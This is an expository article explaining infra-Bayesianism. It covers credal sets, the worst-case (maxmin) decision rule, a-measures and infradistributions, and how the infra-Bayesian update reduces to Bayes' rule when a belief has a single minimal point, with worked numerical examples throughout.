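# How infra-Bayesian updating reduces to Bayesian conditioning and relates to maxmin expected utility

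## Bayesian conditioning, sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for learning and decision-making under uncertainty that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) began publishing in 2020. It belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn how to act from the observations and rewards that follow their actions. A Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with one probability distribution, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent uses an object that behaves like a set of distributions. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each course of action by the distribution in the set under which that action does worst. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the framework's central objects, called infradistributions, generalise the sets of distributions already used elsewhere, which in turn generalise single distributions.

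Infra-Bayesianism takes its sets of probabilities from imprecise probability, which is work in statistics, economics and philosophy that represents belief by more than one distribution. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that the main novelty was the connection between that work and reinforcement learning, along with some generalisation of the objects involved. Some agreement with older theories is therefore by design. The calculations that show how far it extends start from two pieces of standard theory.

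### Conditioning and expected utility

A probability distribution over a finite list of possible states gives each state a number of at least 0, and the numbers add up to 1. For example, a ball drawn from a bag may be red, blue or green. One distribution, P1, gives these colours the probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), in that order. Another, P2, gives them (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). An event is any set of states, and its probability is the sum of its states' probabilities, so "not green" has probability 0.4 under P1 and 0.8 under P2.

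Suppose the agent now learns that the ball is not green, and learns nothing else. Bayesians revise their beliefs by conditioning. After learning an event E, the new probability of any event X is

p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E),

provided that p(E) is above zero. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, split this operation into two steps. First the agent strikes out the states that the observation excludes, which leaves (0.1, 0.3, 0) from P1 and (0.6, 0.2, 0) from P2. Then it divides by what remains, 0.4 in one case and 0.8 in the other, so that the numbers again add up to 1.

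| | Red | Blue | Green | Not green | Red, given not green | Blue, given not green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| P2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The same observation leaves a believer in P1 fairly confident of blue and a believer in P2 fairly confident of red.

A Bayesian who cannot decide between P1 and P2 assigns each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. With equal priors, the two distributions average to (0.35, 0.25, 0.4), and conditioning this average on "not green" gives red a probability of 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. This is above the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.75 because P2 gave the observation twice the probability that P1 did. Conditioning therefore changes the weights from one half each to one third for P1 and two thirds for P2, and 1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 0.75 is again about 0.58. A Bayesian agent learns by shifting weight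 in this way towards hypotheses that gave the observation a higher probability. Rescaling each distribution separately removes the evidence that favoured P2, because it divides out the probability each hypothesis gave the observation.

Beliefs guide choice through expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If an act f yields utility f(s) in state s, its expected utility under p is the probability-weighted sum

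E_p(f) = Σ p(s) f(s),

and the agent chooses the act for which this sum is largest. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is blue and 0 otherwise has expected utility 0.3 under P1 and 0.2 under P2. (All payoffs in the example are in units of utility.) John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising such a sum. Savage's "sure-thing principle" is the axiom that matters most for updating. If two acts have the same consequences whenever E fails to happen, a preference between them may depend only on what they yield when E happens. Expected utility respects this principle because the sum splits into a part for E and a part for everything else, and a part that two acts share cancels when one compares them.

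### Knightian uncertainty and credal sets

All this assumes that the agent has a probability distribution. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics supply the distribution of outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Economists now call the second condition Knightian uncertainty, and they tend to conclude that the distinction affects how people act. Knight himself held that it makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case, because people turn their opinion into odds and treat them like any other odds.

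A problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 suggests that it does make a difference. An urn holds ninety balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution can produce both preferences through expected utility, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins in both bets. How common this pattern is remains disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which it appeared less often than its fame suggests.

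Imprecise probability accommodates the pattern by letting a set of distributions stand for one state of belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi named such a set a credal set. In the usage of infra-Bayesianism a credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The credal set C in the ball example consists of all mixtures of P1 and P2:

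λP1 + (1 − λ)P2 = (0.6 − 0.5λ, 0.2 + 0.1λ, 0.2 + 0.4λ), for λ from 0 to 1.

Across C, the probability of red ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, blue from 0.2 to 0.3, and green from 0.2 to 0.6. These ranges do not fully describe C. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) satisfies all three but is not in C, because every distribution in C that gives blue a probability of 0.3 gives green 0.6.

C also differs from the Bayesian's prior over P1 and P2, although both are built from the same two distributions. The Bayesian averages the distributions using the prior's weights. An agent with Knightian uncertainty over C has no weights to average with, so it needs another way to value a bet.

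### The worst-case rule

One way is to take the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives. For a payoff f this is the lower expectation,

h(f) = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in C.

The expected value of a fixed payoff is linear in λ, so its minimum over λ from 0 to 1 always occurs at an endpoint, and we only need to check P1 and P2. The bet on blue has an expected value of 0.3 under P1 and 0.2 under P2, so h = 0.2. The bet on red has h = 0.1, which is its expected value under P1.

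Lower expectations, unlike ordinary expectations, do not always add up. Bets on red and blue together pay 1 whenever the ball is not green, and their combined lower expectation is 0.4, more than the sum of 0.1 for red and 0.2 for blue. This is because the two bets do worst under different distributions in C. Hedging gains value for the same reason. A full stake on green has a lower expectation of 0.2, but half a stake on red and half on green has a lower expectation of 0.35, higher than a full stake on either colour.

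Maxmin expected utility is the rule of choosing the act with the highest lower expectation. It goes back to work by Abraham Wald and others around 1950, and Gilboa and Schmeidler later identified the preferences that fit it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The rule reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's problem. For bets worth 1, it chooses red over black because their lower expectations are 1/3 and 0, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3. In the ball example, an agent following the rule chooses blue over red, since the lower expectation is 0.2 for blue and 0.1 for red. The Bayesian with equal weights chooses red, with an expectation of 0.35 against 0.25 for blue.

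Many readers will find that choice too pessimistic, since red does much better than blue over most of C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several less pessimistic rules that use the same sets. Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking acts by a weighted average of their best and worst expected values, which puts red above blue when the best case gets more than one quarter of the weight. Levi's own rule permits any act that is best according to at least one member of the set, so here it permits both. An argument for adopting a credal set therefore need not support the worst-case rule, or vice versa.

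### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted more than one distribution

Economists argue for sets of probabilities largely from how people treat ambiguous bets, while Kosoy and Appel came to them from learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior over hypotheses about its environment, and the well-known guarantees assume that the true environment is among them. Theorists call this the realizable setting and say that such a prior has a grain of truth. Under that assumption, the merging-of-opinions theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins ensures that the agent's predictions about what will happen, given how it behaves, converge to the truth. The theorem gives no guarantee if the prior assigns the true environment probability zero.

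Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the failure with a coin. An agent assumes that the flips are independent with a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin alternates heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best the assumption allows. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time, the estimate never settles and keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third. It is 6/9 after the first seven flips, just before eight tails, and 6/17 after those tails, just before sixteen heads. At the end of each run, the estimate favours the side that has just come up, but the next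 run consists entirely of the other side.

A richer prior would handle this case, but Kosoy and Appel doubt that any prior could handle every such case, because an agent cannot use hypotheses that require more computation than it has. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so the agent's hypotheses will not include an exact description of the world. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

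With credal sets, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. Consider an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others follow no rule that the agent could compute. The set of all distributions that give probability 1 to those zeros captures this pattern and assumes nothing about the other bits. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy, asked why a Bayesian could not just average over the same set. Kosoy replied that any average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits the agent knows nothing about. The infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but each hypothesis in it is a convex set of distributions, and the agent can learn that the world lies within one of those sets without learning which member is true. The original *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes the agent as aiming to learn a property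 of the environment when it cannot learn the whole environment.

Partial hypotheses also change which bets an agent will accept. In another of Gelb's examples, a powerful predictor called Omega asks an agent one of two yes-no questions. The agent gains $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. For each question, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that the true answer does not depend on his. Under any single distribution he might hold, at least one answer then has a probability of 50% or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it, and he always bets. Omega foresees both the true answers and Bob's, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal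 set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. For each betting plan, some member of the set makes her lose on average, while declining is worth exactly 0, so she declines. Her caution is a disadvantage when the questioner picks at random, because Bob then earns an average of 5 cents a round and she earns nothing.

So far the framework needs only a credal set and the worst-case rule, and Gelb's introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses credal sets for much of its length. Observations complicate this. An agent that believes P1 alone and learns "not green" assigns red a probability of 0.25. An agent that uses all of C could condition each member separately, which yields every value from 0.25 to 0.75, but Kosoy warns that worst-case choices based on the conditioned set can conflict with the plan the agent would have picked before the observation. She and Appel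 therefore replaced the distributions in the set with a-measures, which are rescaled distributions, each with an added constant.

The infra-Bayesian definitions may need different restrictions to reduce to Bayes' rule, to expected utility and to maxmin expected utility. It is also unclear what such a reduction proves. The rules of Hurwicz and Levi also reduce to expected utility when the set of probabilities has only one member, so agreement in that case gives no reason to prefer the worst-case rule to either of them.

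## How infra-Bayesianism represents a belief, and when that belief is one probability distribution

The a-measures that Kosoy and Appel put in place of probability distributions are pairs (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure. Like a distribution, it gives each state a number of at least 0, but the numbers need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is a constant of at least 0. The pair values a payoff f at

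m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σ m(s) f(s).

Payoffs range from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best. The pair (p, 0) represents an ordinary probability distribution p and assigns each payoff function f its expected value, E_p(f).

Unless m is zero everywhere, it equals λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and the scale λ is the total of m. The value of f is then λE_μ(f) + b. The scale determines how much the value depends on f, and the constant b is utility that the agent counts regardless of f. In the ball example, the pair (½P1, 0.2) values a bet on blue at 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the constant by how the agent handles observations. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their value to b and removes their measure from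 m, which lowers λ.

### Sets with the same worst cases

A belief is a set B of these pairs, and a payoff is worth the lowest value that the set gives it:

h(f) = inf of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B.

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever the set has one. If B consists of (P1, 0) and (P2, 0), then h is the lower expectation for the credal set C, and the bet on blue is again worth 0.2.

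Different sets can give the same h for every payoff. An agent that chooses by the worst case would act the same way with any of these sets, so Kosoy and Appel count them as one belief and represent it by the largest such set. They build this set by adding to B every pair that leaves h unchanged for every payoff.

Adding the limits of sequences in B (closure) doesn't change the infimum of a payoff's values over B, because the value varies continuously with the pair. It can only turn the infimum into a minimum. Adding mixtures (convexity) doesn't change the infimum either. The value of f under a half-and-half mixture of two pairs is halfway between its values under each, so it cannot fall below the lower one.

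Upper completion adds every pair that is the sum of a member of B and a pair whose value is never negative. The second pair need not be an a-measure, because its measure can be negative on some outcomes. For example, the pair with measure −0.1 on red, 0 elsewhere, and constant 0.1 has value 0.1 × (1 − f(red)), which cannot be negative because f(red) is at most 1. Adding it to (P1, 0) gives a measure of (0, 0.3, 0.6) with a constant of 0.1. This is an a-measure whose value for any payoff is at least P1's, so it belongs in the completed set. Adding an a-measure to (P1, 0) could not produce it, because an a-measure cannot reduce the measure on red.

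Kosoy and Appel therefore complete the set with sa-measures, which are pairs whose measure may have negative entries, provided that b plus the sum of those entries is at least 0. They prove that adding all sa-measures to a closed, convex set adds exactly the pairs that never change a worst case, so two different completed sets must give different values to some payoff.

Their later posts allow any bounded payoff, including negative ones and those above 1, which makes upper completion simpler. Only a pair with zero measure and a non-negative constant has a non-negative value for every such payoff, so the completion just adds copies of existing pairs with larger constants.

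### Minimal points and normalisation

A minimal point is a member of the set that does not equal another member plus a nonzero sa-measure. Every member of a closed set is either a minimal point or the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure. The minimal points therefore determine h, and two completed sets with the same minimal points are equal.

For the credal set C, the minimal points are the pairs (p, 0) for every p in C. A calculation doesn't need all of them, because a mixture of minimal points never gives a lower value than the lowest of the points mixed. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extremal minimal points, which are the corners of the set. For C the corners are (P1, 0) and (P2, 0), so checking P1 and P2 was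 enough to find every lower expectation.

An infradistribution must also satisfy some conditions on its minimal points. They must be a-measures, so the negative entries that completion introduces never affect a value. A further condition limits how fast h can change, and an upper bound on the scales of the minimal points is enough to guarantee it. The remaining condition is normalisation:

h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1,

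where 0 and 1 stand for the payoffs that are constant at those numbers. The first equation requires constants b as close to 0 as one likes. The second requires the lowest value of λ + b in the set to be exactly 1.

A set that fails these equations can usually be rescaled. Kosoy and Appel subtract h(0) from every constant, then divide both parts of every pair by h(1) − h(0). For example, the pairs (½P1, 0.2) and (½P2, 0.4) give h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.7. Subtracting 0.2 from the constants and then dividing both parts by 0.5 gives (P1, 0) and (P2, 0.4). The value of the blue bet changes from 0.35 to 0.3. Every other value is shifted and rescaled in the same way, so the agent's ranking of acts does not change.

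The procedure fails when h(0) = h(1), because it would require dividing by zero. This happens exactly when the only minimal point has zero measure, so that no payoff changes the worst case. Kosoy and Appel compare this to the failure of Bayesian conditioning on an event of probability zero.

### The duality theorem

The set is one way to write down an infradistribution, and the function h is another. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two contain the same information. On any finite set of states, and more generally on any compact metric space, infradistributions correspond one to one with functions h from continuous payoffs in [0, 1] to numbers in [0, 1] that have the following properties:

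- h is concave, so h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p)h(f′) for any p between 0 and 1.
- h is monotone, so a payoff that is at least as good in every state is worth at least as much.
- h is normalised, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
- h is uniformly continuous, so sufficiently small changes in a payoff change its value by as little as one likes.

If the scales of the minimal points have an upper bound, h satisfies a stronger condition: it is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the payoff. The function h determines the set, which consists of all pairs (m, b), including those where m is a signed measure, that satisfy m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. This result is a form of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis.

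Concavity means that hedging never lowers value and can raise it, as splitting the stake between red and green did under C. For an ordinary distribution, the two sides of the inequality are always equal because expected value is linear. A function with the properties above comes from a probability distribution exactly when it is linear.

Kosoy and Appel give this as the reason why so many concepts in probability theory have infra-Bayesian counterparts. One can write a concept in terms of expected values, replace the expectation with h, and see whether the result still makes sense. A definition built this way probably reduces to the familiar one when h is linear, but each case needs checking.

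### One minimal point means one distribution

An infradistribution represents the Bayesian case exactly when it has one minimal point, and Aryal and colleagues use this wording when they state how their agent reduces to a Bayesian one. Writers often describe the case more loosely, as an infradistribution with a single element. Aryal and colleagues, for instance, also write that a "singleton infradistribution" recovers ordinary probabilistic evaluation. This is accurate for their program, which stores only the corners. Under the original definition, every infradistribution has more than one element, because upper completion always adds others. The infradistribution for P1 alone contains (P1, b) for every b above 0, the pair with measure (0, 0.3, 0.6) and constant 0.1, and infinitely many other elements.

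If (m, b) is the only minimal point, then h(f) = m(f) + b for every payoff f. Since h(0) = 0, b must be 0, and h(1) = 1 then means that m has a total of 1. Minimal points have no negative entries, so m is a probability distribution and h(f) = E_m(f).

Conversely, in the completion of (p, 0), every other member is (p, 0) plus a nonzero sa-measure, so (p, 0) is the only minimal point.

Without normalisation, a belief with one minimal point would give h(f) = λE_μ(f) + b. If λ is above zero, h ranks acts in the same order as E_μ, but its values are not expected utilities.

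A Bayesian agent usually has several hypotheses and a prior over them, and this belief also has one minimal point. To combine infradistributions using prior weights, one forms the weighted average of one member from each, for every possible choice of members. The resulting h is the weighted average of the original h's. An equal mixture of the infradistributions for P1 and P2 therefore has one minimal point, the averaged distribution (0.35, 0.25, 0.4) with a constant of 0. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. They also define a Knightian mixture, which takes the union of the sets without weights. The Knightian mixture for P1 and P2 gives C once one adds the weighted averages of P1 and P2 and completes the set.

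The condition is stronger than "the agent considers only one distribution". For example, the infradistribution with corners (3P1, 0) and (¼P1, ¾) uses only P1, and it is normalised, since h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If x is E_P1(f), the value of f is the smaller of 3x and ¼x + ¾. A payoff of ½ in every state is therefore worth 0.875, although its expectation under P1 is ½.

On its own, this agent ranks acts as a believer in P1 does, because its value rises whenever x rises. It can choose differently when the infradistribution is one hypothesis among several. In an equal mixture with P2, the bet on red is worth ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45 and the bet on blue is worth ½ × 0.825 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5125, so the agent chooses blue. The Bayesian with equal weights on P1 and P2 chose red. Both agents consider the same two distributions with the same prior weights, and neither has Knightian uncertainty about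 the probabilities within a hypothesis. They choose differently because the scales and constants make value a nonlinear function of expected payoff.

### Crisp infradistributions and the wider classes

Credal sets are more general than single distributions but less general than infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution crisp if all its minimal points have λ = 1 and b = 0. The minimal points are then ordinary distributions, they form a credal set, and h is its lower expectation. Crisp infradistributions also correspond to Peter Walley's lower previsions, a standard foundation of imprecise probability. In the crisp case, the Bayesian agent has a set with one element, provided that "set" means the credal set before completion.

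Relaxing either restriction gives a wider class. An infradistribution is homogeneous if b = 0 at every minimal point, whatever the value of λ. It is translation-invariant, which Kosoy and Appel call C-additive, if λ = 1 at every minimal point, whatever the value of b. Kosoy and Appel also define a cohomogeneous class, in which λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. An infradistribution that belongs to any two of these classes is crisp. Economists have studied preferences that match several of these classes.

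Each class corresponds to an equation for h. These definitions come from the later version of the theory, which allows any bounded payoff function, but the examples in the table use payoffs between 0 and 1. Each example has two corners, (P1, 0) and a variant of P2. The bet against red pays 1 unless the ball is red, so its expected value is 0.9 under P1 and 0.4 under P2.

| Class | Equation for h (a ≥ 0) | Second corner | Bet against red | Half the stake | Half the stake plus a sure ½ |
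|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) | (P2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a h(f) | (2P2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Translation-invariant | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | (P2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) | (½P2, ½) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

In the crisp example, halving the stake halves the value, and adding a sure ½ to the payoff raises the value by exactly ½. In the homogeneous example, halving the stake still halves the value, but adding a sure ½ raises it by more than ½, from 0.4 to 0.95. In the translation-invariant example, adding a sure ½ raises the value by exactly ½, but half the stake is worth more than half of 0.8. In the cohomogeneous example, halving the payoff's shortfall from the best outcome halves the value's shortfall from 1. The full bet's value is 0.3 below 1, and the payoff in the last column, which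 loses only half as much when the ball is red, has a value 0.15 below 1.

The meaning of h changes outside the crisp class. With a credal set, the expected payoff of f is at least h(f) if the true distribution is in the set. In general, a minimal point (λμ, b) guarantees only that the expected payoff under μ is at least (h(f) − b)/λ. For example, the cohomogeneous agent values the bet against red at 0.7. If P1 is true, the bet's expected payoff is at least 0.7, but if P2 is true, the guaranteed minimum is only (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. The constant weakens the bound for P2 without excluding P2 from the set.

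### Contributions and supracontributions

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published from 2025 onwards, measures outcomes by losses, which the agent tries to minimize, so the worst case is a maximum and the prefix "supra" often replaces "infra". It also uses "credal set" for what the original posts call a "crisp infradistribution". The fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, introduces objects more general than credal sets.

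That part replaces a-measures with contributions. A contribution θ gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains zero and is downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. The agent evaluates a loss L by the largest value of Σ θ(s)L(s) over all θ in the set. Downward closure has the same purpose as upper completion, since adding smaller contributions to the set never increases this maximum.

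Setting L = 1 − f translates a supracontribution back into a-measures. If a contribution θ has total λ, then 1 minus the expected loss equals θ(f) + 1 − λ, which is the value that the a-measure (θ, 1 − λ) gives to f. A supracontribution therefore describes a set of a-measures with λ + b = 1, as in the cohomogeneous class. It corresponds to an infradistribution if at least one of its contributions has total 1, which makes h(0) = 0. The supracontribution that contains only zero doesn't meet this condition, because it gives every outcome a loss of 0.

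*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives two interpretations of the missing measure. One treats a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest number p for which p times that distribution is in the supracontribution. In the cohomogeneous example, P1 has membership 1 and P2 has membership ½. A credal set is the crisp case because it either contains a distribution or does not.

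The other reading treats the missing measure as the probability of a logical contradiction. In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay but the blackmailer has predicted a refusal. The letter then arrives only if there are termites, which has probability 0.01, and paying would contradict the prediction. The model drops this 0.01 and keeps a contribution with a total of 0.99.

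Dropped measure carries no loss, so contradictory predictions do not raise the worst-case loss. With losses scaled so that $1 million counts as 1, paying has a worst-case expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, which occurs when the prediction is correct. Refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.01, so the agent refuses.

A reader of the same post pointed out in a comment that contributions correspond one to one with the weighted probability measures that Halpern and Leung had already studied. Halpern and Leung's decision rule minimises weighted expected regret, where regret is the gap between what an act achieves and what the best act would have achieved. The infra-Bayesian rule is instead a weighted form of maxmin expected utility.

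## The infra-Bayesian update and how it becomes Bayes' rule

Kosoy and Appel gave a-measures scales and constants so that an agent would rank acts the same way after an observation as it did when planning ahead. Like Bayesian conditioning, the infra-Bayesian update removes the states that the observation excludes and rescales, but the agent also records the utility it would have received in those states. If the credal set contains a single distribution, this record has no effect on the result and the update is Bayes' rule. If the set contains several distributions, the record can affect which bet the agent prefers.

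### The update on an event

Let Z be the event that the agent observes. The update also needs the off-event payoff g, which gives the payoff the agent would have received in each state outside Z. In what Kosoy and Appel call the raw update, the agent replaces every pair (m, b) in its belief with

(m_Z, b + m(g outside Z)).

Here m_Z is the measure m restricted to the states in Z, and m(g outside Z) is the sum of m(s)g(s) over the other states. For example, if we update P1 on the observation "not green", with an off-event payoff of ½ for green, the measure shrinks to (0.1, 0.3) on red and blue, and the constant rises from 0 to 0.6 × ½ = 0.3.

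In Aryal and colleagues' program, g comes from a return function that scores complete histories of actions and observations. The agent uses the same function to score the histories it has ruled out and the ones that remain possible. The raw update is linear, so it turns a mixture of two pairs into the same mixture of their updates. It therefore creates no new corners, and the program only has to update the corners it already stores.

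The new pairs usually need normalising, which takes the same shift and rescaling as for any other set.

The same update has a second form, in terms of the function h. After the observation, a payoff f only has to cover the states in Z, but h values payoffs that cover every state. The agent therefore extends f with g. Write f★g for the payoff that equals f in Z and g outside it. A pair that has gone through the raw update values f at

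m_Z(f) + m(g outside Z) + b = m(f★g) + b,

which is the value that the original pair gave to f★g. The lowest such value over the whole set is h(f★g), and normalising it gives

(h|Z,g)(f) = [h(f★g) − h(0★g)] / [h(1★g) − h(0★g)].

Call the denominator P_g(Z). On sets, the complete update sends each pair (m, b) to

(1/P_g(Z)) × (m_Z, b + m(g outside Z) − h(0★g)).

### One distribution: the off-event payoff cancels

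Suppose that the belief has one minimal point, (p, 0), so that h is the ordinary expectation under p. Let K be the expected payoff from outside Z, which is the sum of p(s)g(s) over the states that the observation rules out. The three terms in the formula are then

h(f★g) = Σ p(s)f(s) over s in Z, plus K

h(0★g) = K

h(1★g) = p(Z) + K.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes K from the numerator, and subtracting it from the third removes K from the denominator. What remains is

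(h|Z,g)(f) = [Σ p(s)f(s) over s in Z] / p(Z) = E_p(f | Z).

This is the conditional expectation of f, whatever g is. If f is a bet that pays 1 when an event X happens, this becomes p(X and Z)/p(Z), the usual formula for Bayesian conditioning.

For P1 and "not green", K is 0.6 times the payoff for green. With g = 0, a bet on red is worth (0.1 − 0)/(0.4 − 0) = 0.25. With g = 1, it is worth (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), which is also 0.25. In terms of pairs, the update with g = 1 cuts the measure to (0.1, 0.3), raises the constant to 0.6, subtracts that 0.6, and divides by 0.4, giving (0.25, 0.75) with a constant of 0.

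The derivation relies on the same additivity that makes expected utility satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. Beliefs with one minimal point have this property, but a belief that uses only one distribution can still lack it. For example, the infradistribution with corners (3P1, 0) and (¼P1, ¾) assigns a payoff with expectation x the smaller of 3x and ¼x + ¾. After "not green", the value of a bet on red is 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35, when g = 0, and 0.025/0.1 = 0.25 when g = 1. The second value agrees with Bayes' rule because every payoff used to calculate it has an expectation of at least 0.6, where h is the straight line ¼x + ¾.

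### Several distributions: it does not cancel

In a credal set each distribution has its own K. If green would have paid ½, then K is 0.3 under P1 and 0.1 under P2. The terms of the formula can also have their worst cases under different distributions, as they do for C:

| Payoff if red, blue, green | Under P1 | Under P2 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, ½ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, ½ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
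| 0, 1, ½ (bet on blue) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1, 0, ½ (bet on red) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

After the update, the bet on blue is worth (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1/3, and the bet on red is worth (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1/2. The 0.4 for red includes P1's off-event term of 0.3, but the agent subtracts only P2's off-event term of 0.1, so 0.2 of P1's term remains in the numerator.

Other off-event payoffs give different results. The two middle columns of the next table show what each corner of C becomes, written as the measure on red and blue followed by the constant.

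| g on green | P1 becomes | P2 becomes | Bet on blue | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.25, 0.75), 0 | (1.5, 0.5), 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ½ | (1/6, 1/2), 1/3 | (1, 1/3), 0 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.125, 0.375), 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25), 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The agent prefers the bet on blue if a green ball would have paid less than ¼, and the bet on red if it would have paid more. Once a Bayesian learns that the ball is not green, their preference between the two bets does not depend on what a green ball would have paid.

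None of the updated beliefs in the table is crisp. With g = 0, P2 becomes a measure with a total of 2 and remains a minimal point, whereas a crisp infradistribution allows only totals of 1. This can't be inferred from the values of the two bets alone, because a credal set with corners (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5) would give the same values, 0.5 for blue and 0.25 for red. The difference appears when the agent halves its stake on blue and adds a sure ½, for a payoff of ½ on red and 1 on blue. This payoff is worth 0.75 under the credal set but 0.875 under the updated belief, the smaller of 0.875 from P1 and 1.25 from P2.

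The update sometimes preserves crispness. In Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3. If the agent learns that the ball is not red, and a red ball would have paid a fixed amount, then K is the same for every distribution and cancels as it does in the Bayesian case. The update then gives the same credal set as conditioning each distribution separately.

For C, the updated measures from P1 and P2 have totals of 1 and 2 when g = 0, 2/3 and 4/3 when g = ½, and ½ and 1 when g = 1. P2's total is always twice P1's, which preserves the evidence for P2 that separate conditioning divides out.

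### What the off-event payoff means

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal essay that works through the update with pictures, treats g as a measure of how much the agent cares about what did not happen, with 0 for indifference. Kosoy and Appel also initially equated g = 0 with not caring about what did not happen. They noted that g = 0 gives the closest parallels to probability theory, since P_g(Z) is then the lower expectation of a bet on Z.

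They later concluded that g = 1 is better than g = 0 for an agent that doesn't care about states outside Z. With g = 0, those states get the worst possible payoff, so a worst-case agent gives most weight to the distributions that made them likely, which are the ones that gave the observation a low probability. With g = 1, those states get the best possible payoff, and the worst case tends to come from distributions that gave the observation a high probability.

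In C, P1 sets the value of fewer payoffs when g rises from 0 to 1. With g = 0, it sets the value of any payoff that gives red more than a fifth of what it gives blue. With g = 1, it does so only if red gets more than 0.8 plus a fifth of what blue gets. In both cases P2, which gives "not green" a higher probability, sets the value of all other payoffs.

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* draws a different lesson from its example of someone searching a dark room for a phone. Two bell-shaped priors put the phone at opposite ends of the room, and the searcher sees a red light blinking towards the right. With g = 0, the essay finds that the update applies Bayes' theorem to each prior, except that both share a denominator. This fits the ball example, where the agent divides both measures by 0.4. With g = 1, the essay reports that the prior that explained the light badly gains a great deal of mass,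 and interprets this as the caution of a searcher who never discards the alternative.

The ball example does not support that interpretation. P1 explained "not green" badly, and as g goes from 0 to 1, its measure halves and its constant grows from 0 to ½. The constant raises the value of every payoff under P1, so P1 is less often the worst case and has less influence on the agent's choices.

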